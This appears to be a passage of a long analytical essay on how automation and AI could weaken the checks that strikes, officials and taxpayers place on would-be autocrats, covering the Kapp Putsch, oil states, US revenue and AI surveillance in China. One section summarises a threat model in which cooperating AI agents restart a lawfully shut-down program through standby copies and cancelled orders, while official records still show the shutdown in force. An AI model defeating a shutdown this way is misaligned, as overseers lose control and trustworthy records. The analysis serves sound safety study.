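Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the coup's failure. Schneider credits the unions, in a history published by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the Social Democrats. The historian David Clay Large, in the encyclopedia entry *Kapp Putsch*, calls the idea that Berlin's workers saved the republic single-handedly a "persistent mythology". He argues that the conservative officials who would not cooperate and the army leaders who neither fought the coup nor helped it mattered just as much. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers, the senior officials and the shallowness of the venture, though he was one of those officials and had an interest in the answer. Weimarer Republik's *March 1920*, which draws on the historian Eberhard Kolb, lists the strike, the workers' resistance and the ministries' "wait-and-see" strategy as reasons the coup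 failed.

Another explanation is Allied opposition. Goodspeed's *The Conspirators* (1961) argues that the Allies would never have permitted a military dictatorship in Germany, and that Seeckt and other responsible officers knew it. That could explain why the army command kept its distance from a coup that many officers sympathised with, but it cannot explain why the coup collapsed in only four days.

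The order of events suggests that officials delayed Kapp and that strikers then ended the coup before more officials could side with him. The bank and the ministries refused to cooperate on the first day, before the strike had spread beyond Berlin, and left Kapp with a chancellery he could not use. But many officials were waiting rather than resisting, and in the eastern provinces a considerable number sided with Kapp. The Prussian government later dismissed 88 district administrators and six more senior officials for their willingness to follow him. If he had looked secure after two weeks, others would probably have followed, much as officers do in Singh's account of coups. The strike made that very unlikely, because anyone without light or running water could see that Kapp did not control the country.

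Both refusals also depended on circumstances that had disappeared by 1933. In 1920, Brecht points out, officials could refuse Kapp in the name of the constitutional president. In 1933 the president himself appointed Hitler chancellor, so loyalty to the president meant serving the new government. An AI system trained to obey lawful orders would face the same difficulty. The unions did not strike in 1933 either, and Schneider counts mass unemployment among the reasons. Strikers have less leverage when they are easy to replace, so automation could weaken a future strike long before anyone attempts a coup.

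### How often civil resistance works

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compares the success rates of major violent and nonviolent campaigns by non-state groups against governments between 1900 and 2006. The sample contains more than 200 violent and more than 100 nonviolent campaigns, according to Wikiwand's *Erica Chenoweth*. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent.

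Part of their explanation is that peaceful movements attract more people. The other part is that they make loyalty shifts more likely, in which soldiers, officials or judges stop obeying the government. Changing sides is less dangerous for them when the opposition is not trying to kill them, and soldiers are more likely to disobey an order to shoot people who are unarmed. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*, Chenoweth named such shifts, especially among security forces, as one of four things a successful campaign needs.

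The comparison does not prove that nonviolence caused the higher success rate, because peaceful movements may form more often where a government's own people are already wavering. Berlin is also unusual because the strikers were defending an elected government that had called for the strike, whereas most campaigns challenge a government in office.

Success rates have since fallen for both nonviolent and violent campaigns. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth uses preliminary data up to 2017 and says nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 50 percent of the time on average over the century, but 33 percent of the time in the most recent eight years. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports her later figures, which show that under 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Nonviolent campaigns used to succeed about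 twice as often as violent ones and now succeed about four times as often. Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 percent of campaigns since 2010 were defeated, but it counts only mass movements demanding democracy.

Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to governments that respond more cleverly and partly to the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent since 2010. Recent campaigns also rely more on street demonstrations, which are quick to organise but do not by themselves stop anything a government needs.

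The Berlin strike stopped the coup even though Ehrhardt's men did not change sides and were still shooting civilians on their way out of the city. The strikers won by withdrawing services, so they did not have to persuade the soldiers. Robot soldiers would threaten civil resistance because no crowd could win them over. Machines that replace clerks and train drivers would also threaten it, because strikers would have less to withdraw.

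### What Kapp could automate today

By 2026, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) could do much of the office work that Kapp could not get done. They could not run a country's physical services on their own. There is much less evidence from governments than about what the models can do.

Computers already make most government payments, and an AI agent could prepare a payroll for 5,000 soldiers without any robots. But Kapp's problem was authority. The Reichsbank had enough clerks, but they would not accept his signature. A modern plotter would need valid credentials, or control of whoever issues them. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, left after a dispute with Elon Musk's cost-cutting team over access to the system that makes most federal payments. The Treasury secretary then granted access, and a court soon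 restricted it. The dispute took place inside an elected government and no AI replaced Lebryk, but it suggests that one official's refusal may last only until a superior overrules it, and that a court can still intervene afterwards.

**Drafting and publishing orders.** Large writes that the plotters needed three days to find someone to type their manifesto. According to Körner, Kapp issued a proclamation on the first day, so the story may be exaggerated or refer to another document. A language model would have produced the text in seconds, and publishing a decree online needs no printers. The modern counterpart of the stamps Brecht carried off is a digital signing key, which an official can revoke.

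Governments have mostly used AI to help officials with such work. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, published in June 2025, participants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity in its own trial. Both trials took place in late 2024, with much weaker models than those of 2026, so we can infer little from them about what agents can do now.

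Two other cases come closer to replacing an official's judgement. In 2025 an engineer on Musk's team wrote an AI tool that flagged more than 2,000 US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had valued some contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. The department said its staff reviewed the decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made Rama responsible for how it worked. Neither government let the software hold an office's legal powers by itself. Still, the contracts tool shows that an outsider may be able to quickly produce a list of decisions that would once have required a department's cooperation, even if many of them are bad.

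In 1920 telephone operators could cut off a city's telephone service by leaving their switchboards. Automatic exchanges replaced them decades before modern AI, so a walkout would no longer stop calls. AI agents could monitor a network, reroute traffic and write the government's announcements. Repairing cables and masts still takes technicians, or robots that could do their work, but a network can run for some time without repairs. Controlling the network matters more than staffing it. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, the plotters had not closed every channel, so the president was able to appear on television by video call and urge people to resist.

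Software already balances supply and demand on electricity grids, and AI agents could take over more of the planning. Handling fuel, switching some equipment by hand and repairing faults still require people on site or capable robots. Agents could therefore keep a grid running for longer without its workers' cooperation, but whoever controlled it would still need those workers as breakdowns accumulated. An automated ministry also depends on them more than a paper one did. Brecht's colleagues could have drafted a decree without electricity, but a data centre that loses grid power stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, unless someone delivers more.

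**Rail.** Driverless trains have run for years on some metro lines and on a mining railway in Western Australia. They rely on purpose-built control systems and equipment rather than general AI agents. Most main lines still have drivers, signalling staff and track workers. In 2026, agents could write timetables and assign trains, but replacing a striking railway workforce would take years of investment or robots that did not yet exist in large numbers.

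A general strike would therefore still hurt the plotters, and a long one would also cut wage-tax revenue. Civil servants' refusal to cooperate looks like a much less reliable defense. If AI agents already handled payments and paperwork before a coup, the plotters would not have to recruit any clerks, provided the agents accepted their orders.

### Who can switch the administration off

That condition shifts power to whoever runs the computer systems. A cloud provider's staff, a ministry's system administrators or the people who issue digital identities could block an automated government as effectively as the Reichsbank blocked Kapp. A supplier may also refuse the state, as Anthropic did in 2026. Automation therefore replaces one group's veto with another's. The new holders might use it against plotters or against a lawful government, or might be the plotters themselves.

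*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. It defines the term as a condition in which civilian authorities lose a declared power over important AI systems, such as the power to shut one down, and have no independent way to restore it. The authorities may keep all their legal powers and even own the hardware. Unlike Kapp, who held the building but lacked the stamps, these officials would still have both, but the infrastructure would determine which of their decisions could take effect.

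The paper is a threat model, a worked-out account of how something could go wrong. It describes an imaginary defence system in which five AI agents handle planning, cloud scheduling, cyber defence, identity and continuity of service. In the scenario, the government has just lawfully shut down a high-risk AI program. Four emergency powers are in force, each approved by a different office for a reasonable purpose.

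The shutdown can fail in two ways. In the first, the scheduling agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy. The shutdown order covers only copies that existed when the official issued it, so the continuity agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, starts the standby copy. In the second, the planning agent marks the program as critical and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who ordered the shutdown as missing from the emergency roster. The flag cancels the order, and the continuity agent restarts the original program. The official record still shows the shutdown in force.

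No agent can undo the shutdown alone from the starting position, and none breaks a rule. But of the 31 groups that five agents can form (2^5 − 1, counting single agents as groups), 10 can undo it. Similarly, no emergency power is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. A reviewer who checked each agent and each power separately from that starting position would find nothing wrong.

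Independent monitoring and a separate login let the officials see that the program is running and stop it again, but the continuity agent can restart it. The dependable remedy is to take away the agent's ability to restart the program. One way is to record a final stop where no agent can change it and make every restart depend on that record. If the record goes offline, however, legitimate services may not be able to restart either, and a country under attack might not accept that risk.

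Sahoo and Shenk assume that the order is lawful and that each agent follows fixed rules, without learning, planning or scheming. Their model has no deadlines. They derived the results by hand from rules they chose themselves, without code or an experiment. They therefore show that such a failure is possible in one invented design, but not that it is likely in a real one. By their own account they demonstrate only a precursor of capture, and nobody has observed the full sequence. One part of the design has a real counterpart in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software. Its controllers keep restoring whatever state an administrator has declared, so they can undo a shutdown that leaves the declaration unchanged.

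Sahoo and Shenk do not predict an AI coup either. Political power, they write, "is not stored in a data centre", and a takeover would still need people with a political aim, institutions that comply and some means of coercion. A faction or a provider could supply the aim and keep full control of the agents. The lawful government would then lose control even though the AI was working as its operators intended.

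Such a loss would also be harder to notice than the shutdown of 1920. Berliners knew within two days that the capital had stopped working, because the trams weren't running and the taps were dry. An automated administration could keep paying salaries and answering letters throughout a takeover. In Sahoo and Shenk's account, officials discover the loss only when they try to stop something and can't.

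## Oil states and governments that do not need their taxpayers

Kapp's opponents in Berlin withheld their labour. People can also withhold money, because most governments depend on taxing what people earn. Oil-exporting states depend much less on these taxes. A small workforce can run an oilfield, and the income can pay for an army, a police force and a civil service. Political scientists have long argued about whether this makes rulers less accountable. The question matters for AI because taxes on highly automated companies could one day fund other governments the way oil funds Kuwait's.

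A *rentier state* is one whose government relies largely on rents, meaning income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield. The *political resource curse* is the claim that such income makes countries less democratic or keeps autocrats in power longer.

### How oil money could weaken accountability

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil wealth might hinder democracy. A government with enough oil money can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little have less reason to ask where the money goes. The government can also spend more on jobs, subsidies and favours, which makes opposition less attractive. It can afford more police and soldiers. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes and help produce democracy.

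The idea about taxes comes from early modern England and France, where people demanded representation when monarchs tried to raise more revenue. Not everyone thinks it applies elsewhere. Ross quotes the scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* provides more direct evidence from an experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The government introduced property tax collection in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large city where almost nobody had ever paid a formal tax. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. The share of people who went to town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. Since nearly nine in ten owners still paid nothing, being asked to pay may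 have mattered more than paying. But the experiment tested the introduction of a tax, and people who have paid taxes all their lives might not lose interest in politics if the demands stop.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10 and measuring oil reliance as fuel exports' share of GDP. The analysis controlled for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and each country's democracy score five years earlier. Each extra percentage point of oil reliance was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a country with oil reliance of around 45 percent, like Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, that implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower than that of a similar country with no fuel exports.

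Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. Farming employs many people, and the money goes to private producers before the state gets any. This result matters most for the comparison with AI, because it suggests that any product might do the same damage as oil if few people are needed to produce it and the money goes directly to the state.

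The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. In Ross's model, its democracy score falls by 0.93 points within five years if its income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Oil states may also differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Researchers can account for these differences with *fixed effects*, which compare each country with itself at other times. When Ross tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a result that appears only in a footnote.

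Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison in their 2011 challenge. Using data going back to 1800, they found no tendency for oil or other resources to make countries less democratic. By their count, 45 of 53 resource-reliant states had either benefited politically or felt no effect. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and agreed with them about the period before 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers.

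Andersen and Ross attribute the break to a change in who received the profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money began to reach the rulers. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo drew conclusions from the oil states alone. Most oil states became more democratic over time, but other states democratised more.

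The timing fits the theory well, but it also fits a regional explanation, since many of the big producers are in the Middle East and North Africa, where other events of those decades may have kept autocrats in power. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on whether a curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and reached a similar view of authoritarian regimes. The evidence that oil destroys working democracies is weaker. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that the windfall has not fundamentally transformed its politics, although a few years is a short test.

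### Kuwait's budget and Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait's government expects to collect 16.3 billion dinars, or about $53 billion, in fiscal year 2026/27. It expects 12.8 billion of that, or 79 percent, to come from oil, according to The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait approves 2026/2027 budget; deficit set to surge to 9.8 billion dinars*. Taxes supply very little of the rest. In 2024/25, a better year for oil, the government earned 19.4 billion dinars from oil and 606 million from taxes and fees, according to the final accounts reported in Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts*. Taxes and fees made up less than 3 percent of its revenue that year.

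Kuwait's government devotes 76 percent of its planned spending to salaries and subsidies, and it employs most Kuwaiti citizens who have a job. The private sector relies mostly on the labour of foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of the population and cannot vote.

Kuwait had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf despite its oil wealth. From 1963 its members questioned ministers and drove some from office. But the ruling family could close it. Emirs suspended the parliament from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved it in May 2024. In August 2026 the government approved changes to the citizenship law that strip naturalised Kuwaitis of political rights, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Weeks later, the Court of Cassation sentenced many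 members of the dissolved parliament to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

Kuwait's emir could dissolve parliament without risking the state's income, because the oil money arrived whether or not Kuwaitis accepted the decision. This does not prove that oil caused the dissolution, which followed years of deadlock between parliament and cabinet. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress even though Peru's government relied mainly on taxes. Oil removed one possible deterrent, the loss of tax revenue, but it is hard to say how much that would have mattered to the emir.

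Kuwait may soon test whether taxation leads people to demand a voice in government, as it seems to have done in Congo. Its budget balances only if oil sells for $90.50 a barrel, and the finance ministry has assumed $57. The government was considering new taxes in early 2026, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit* (2026). It could delay them, though, because a decree now lets it draw on savings set aside for future generations, within strict caps, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026).

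### What Norway shows

Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The usual explanation is that its institutions came before the oil. When oil companies made the first large discovery there in 1969, Norway had been an independent democracy since 1905 and had capable officials, working courts and a critical press. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) accept this explanation and warn that few countries could copy Norway.

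Statistical work also suggests that earlier institutions matter. In a study of 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found initial evidence of a curse when they did not control for institutions that already promoted democracy. Venezuela fits the pattern too. It had been a major oil exporter for a generation before its democracy began in 1958, and that democracy lasted four decades before it decayed under Hugo Chávez and his successor.

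Norway is still a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the state continues to need its people to work. Its governments put most of the oil money into a savings fund, worth more than $300,000 per person by 2025, and limited how much of it they could spend each year. They also kept taxing wages and consumption heavily. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can stop oil from replacing taxes, but not how such a democracy would fare if it no longer needed its taxpayers.

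### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine think AI could make taxpayers unnecessary. A state that taxes workers gains when they become more productive, so it has a reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts. A company that needs skilled staff has to treat them well. If AI does the work more cheaply, the state can live on taxes from the companies that own or use AI, and neither the state nor the companies will profit from investing in ordinary people. Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*. They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and oil runs out.

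The essays also explain why some oil states treat their people well anyway. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and in both countries one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers spend on welfare when they need it to survive. Oman's sultan had fought an armed rebellion in his first years in power. If fear of another revolt is why he paid for hospitals, automated police and soldiers would put such spending at risk, because a ruler who no longer feared a revolt could cut it.

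*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments, markets and culture have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could function without people. Voting and consumer choice help, but so does states' need for workers, recruits and taxpayers. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose influence, even if every AI system does what its operators ask. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who will own the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues think those owners could also eventually lose control as decisions become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow.

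Such a slow decline could make a takeover easier, because a would-be autocrat would have less to fear from people whose taxes and work the state did not need. The decline would not itself be a takeover, because it does not require a small group to seize anything.

A common proposal is to tax the profits of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the payments would protect people from poverty but would also make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Kuwaitis, who have government salaries and no parliament, are in much the same position.

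### Where the comparison breaks down

Probably the best argument against a simple link between paying taxes and having power is that people who pay little tax can still benefit from elections. Around two in five American households owe no federal income tax in a typical year, and they keep the vote. Retired Americans take more out of the federal budget than they put in, yet politicians of both parties are afraid to cut their pensions. A democracy that automates its economy starts with elections that can remove its leaders, whereas Kuwaitis have never been able to vote out their emir.

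The comparison with pensioners has limits. Pensioners live among voters who work, many of whom expect to need a pension themselves. An election also constrains a leader only if officials and soldiers act on the result. In Seoul they largely did. If AI had replaced them as well as the taxpayers, far fewer people would have been there to enforce the vote.

Ownership could be far more widespread than it is in an oil state. People who hold shares in automated companies, directly or through a pension fund, have an income that does not depend on a minister's goodwill. The richest tenth of American households now own most of the shares, so spreading ownership would take deliberate policy. Alaska shares income through the state on a small scale, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend proved easy to cut, though voters had some leverage. The governor cut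 it by about half in 2016, and the state's politicians have argued about the amount every year since. The candidate who won the next election for governor had promised to restore it.

AI profits also go first to companies, much as oil profits did before the 1970s, and a company can move its profits or data centres abroad but can't move an oilfield. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that a government becomes a rentier state only when it captures the money. If a government failed to tax AI, it would become poorer and power would shift towards the companies. If it succeeded, it could pay its citizens generously, but it would also need them less than a government that had failed.

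Oil states and companies that use AI also depend on different customers. Kuwait sells its oil abroad and does not need Kuwaitis to buy it. Companies that use AI sell mostly to businesses and households at home, and households cannot keep buying without income. Drago and Laine answer that companies, states and very rich people could trade among themselves and pursue their own projects, so that production gradually stopped serving ordinary consumers. That is possible, but consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of American GDP, so the economy would have to change a great deal before most companies could do without it.

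### If labour's share of US income fell by a third

The United States is a long way from Kuwait's position. In fiscal year 2025, the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, with 51 percent coming from individual income taxes, 33 percent from payroll taxes for pensions and health insurance, 9 percent from corporate income taxes, and 7 percent from customs duties and other sources.

Payroll taxes fall almost entirely on wages. Individual income tax also falls on dividends, capital gains and business income. If we assume that two-thirds of individual income tax comes from wages, taxes on work supply 34 + 33 = 67 percent of federal revenue.

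Now suppose that labour's share of national income falls by a third, while total income and tax rates stay the same. Taxes on work drop from 67 to about 45 for every 100 the government used to collect. What happens to total revenue depends on how the government taxes the income that workers have lost and owners have gained:

| Tax on the income that moves from workers to owners | Total revenue | Share tied to wages |
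|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 67% |
| No tax | 78 | 58% |
| Same average rate as other non-wage income | 86 | 52% |
| Same average rate as wages | 100 | 45% |

The third row assumes that wages and benefits start at about half of national income, so a fall of a third moves about 16.5 percent of national income to owners. The other half of national income currently yields about 26 of every 100 dollars of revenue. At that rate, the income that moves would yield about 8 dollars. These figures are rough, and they assume that everyone's wages fall by the same proportion. If AI replaced highly paid professionals first, revenue would fall further, because they pay higher tax rates.

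Even after such a large change, the federal government would collect about half its revenue from taxes on work. If it taxed the new profits like wages, labour's share would have to fall by about 96 percent before taxes on work made up as small a share of revenue as all taxes and fees do in Kuwait. But the government's interests would change long before then. In the last row of the table, taxes on profits and other non-wage income supply nearly half of revenue, a larger share than oil supplies in Norway. Much would depend on whether that money came from thousands of companies or only five.

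Growth could hide the change. If the economy grew by half while labour's share fell by a third, total wages would stay the same (1.5 × ⅔ = 1), and so would the taxes on them. The government would need workers less, even though they would be no poorer on average.

### What labour's share does and doesn't measure

Labour's share of American income is already falling. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, December 2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at a steady 60 percent or so for over a century, but their broader measure also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the two figures do not show a sudden ten-point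 drop. On the narrower measure, the share was about 58 percent in 1970, and much of the decline came before modern AI existed. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things. It is not yet clear how much AI has added.

Forecasters expect the larger change to take decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress in AI, so they might give earlier dates now. Wages could also fall well before that point, since an employer needs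 only a machine that is good enough and cheap. Or they could hold up for years afterwards if people still had to do the physical work. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the scenario where AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but bad enough to take seriously.

A fall in labour's share of national income would not by itself show that people had lost political power. Oil lowers labour's share in Norway because so much of the country's income comes from the oilfields, but Norwegians still choose their governments. Political power can also shift while labour's share barely changes. American workers received about the same share in 1960 as in 1970, but most Black adults in the Deep South could not vote in 1960, and most could by 1970.

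Labour's share is more useful to watch together with the things that turn economic weight into political influence, such as whether governments respect election results, whether [strikes still hurt](#), and where the treasury gets its money. The last is the easiest to follow, because the US Treasury publishes its receipts by source every month. Kuwait also publishes its accounts, and Kuwaitis knew for decades that oil funded their government.

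## Surveillance and censorship with AI in China

A government that does not need its people's taxes still has to stop them from organising against it. That used to take many people to watch, listen and report, and some of them could warn a neighbour or look away. In China, software now does much of this monitoring. The Chinese Communist Party's use of AI offers some of the best evidence on how far machines can replace the people who keep a regime informed, though it is not a takeover, since the Party already holds power.

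### How police in Xinjiang select people

Police systems of this kind collect data, link it to individuals, flag some of those people as suspicious and send officers to deal with them. One of the best-documented examples is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, examines the phone app that connects officers to the platform. A German security company reverse-engineered a version of the app from November 2017. The company had no password and could not examine the central system, so parts of the platform remain unknown.

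Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones collect some of the data automatically, and people collect much of the rest. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit homes regularly. These visitors type what they learn into apps, including a person's height, blood type, religious status and contacts abroad. The work is exhausting, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red from it.

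Linking records takes far fewer people. The platform attaches each record to a national identity number, so a phone's location, a car's movements and a household's electricity use can all appear in one profile.

The platform seems to flag people mostly by simple rules. For example, it tells officers to investigate anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. It also flags people who use more electricity than normal or leave their registered area without permission, and the app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officials chose what counts as suspicious, and the software applies their choices to everyone. Human Rights Watch could not determine how much advanced data analysis the central system added, but concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised.

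The platform then sends officers on "investigative missions", in which they question the person or the family, look through phones and report whether the case needs more police attention. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked police bulletins about the platform. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform produced 24,412 names. The authorities put 15,683 of these people in internment camps and formally arrested another 706. Officers could not find some of the others, and some had died but other people were still using their identity cards. The bulletin also describes some students and government officials as "difficult to handle". China's government says the documents are fabricated and the camps are vocational training centres, but specialists who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them authentic.

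So people still acted at nearly every step, but they had little room to disagree. About two-thirds of those flagged that week lost their freedom. Early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, yet police had orders to follow it without question, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government.

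The app also monitors the officers, recording their location when they submit a report and scoring how well they complete their tasks. Failing at those tasks could be dangerous, because the same campaign detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal. In Seoul, soldiers could move slowly without openly refusing an order. A commander with a live record of every unit's position and unfinished tasks would have noticed the delay sooner. By making quiet refusal harder to hide, surveillance can weaken the check that comes from needing people's cooperation, even if it replaces none of them.

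### City brains, courts and censors

Systems elsewhere in China are less intrusive but have a similar design. Many cities run a "city brain", a control centre that combines data from cameras, sensors and public services. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal, and by 2021 it reportedly used at least 290,000 cameras. One town in the district ordered software to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that such a system in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers made the arrest within 17 minutes.

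In 2025 many police forces announced that they had adopted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for tasks such as assessing risks and directing patrols. Ryan and colleagues judged these uses to be at an early stage. Most of their evidence comes from procurement notices and official announcements, which show what an agency wanted or claimed but not how well the technology worked.

China is also beginning to use software to supervise prosecutors. In Shanghai, prosecutors can still be more lenient than the model recommends, but they have to explain why and send an approval form to a superior, which takes extra work and leaves a record. This applies when they want to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting, or prefer probation to the prison sentence it recommends.

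AI has gone further in censorship. Chinese law requires internet companies to censor their users, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built systems that scan text, images and video and delete banned material within seconds, and they sell these tools to smaller companies. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still needed people to understand satire, coded language, sudden political changes, and languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Models have improved greatly since then, so companies probably need fewer reviewers now, at least for Chinese. Minority languages are harder because there is less text to train on and little commercial demand, but the state is paying for models that can monitor these languages.

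Generative models can also replace a banned fact with an official version, which may be harder for a reader to notice than a deleted post. The ASPI researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang. According to an interview published by the news agency IPS, the model answered that the signs carried "incorrect statements" based on "prejudice and lies".

Private companies supply much of this technology but have little power to withhold it. The party writes the rules, buys many of the products and can punish any owner. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, disappeared from public view for about three months after criticising financial regulators in 2020. A ruler's dependence on technology suppliers is therefore a much weaker check in China than it might be elsewhere.

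### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early test of whether local unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the purchases then prevent unrest. The four economists took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

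The evidence is fairly clear that unrest leads police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. To check that unrest was the cause, the economists used weather, since a thunderstorm can change whether a protest happens on a given day but has no obvious direct effect on police budgets. When they looked only at the unrest that weather and simultaneous unrest elsewhere in China could predict, they found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate is somewhat fragile because it depends on a random division of the data, and the median over 100 different divisions was 0.24.

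It is harder to tell whether AI reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different prefectures reacted to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. In their basic estimate, where police had an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in how favourable the weather was to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of AI reduced this effect by 0.23, or about a quarter, so in a prefecture two standard deviations above the average it would be half as large (0.46). AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the weather's effect more than AI alone did, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

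The economists also checked whether well-equipped prefectures were simply better governed. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not reduce the effect of the weather on unrest, which suggests that police use mattered. But nobody assigned the technology at random, and the basic estimate of its effect is only weakly significant, though it becomes more significant with more controls. The unrest figures come from news reports, so if police with better surveillance also kept more protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. The economists found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

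Police departments also hired significantly fewer people a year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence of AI replacing staff in a security force, although people still had to act on what the desk officers found.

The companies benefited as well. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, including commercial ones, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation that then strengthens repression. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

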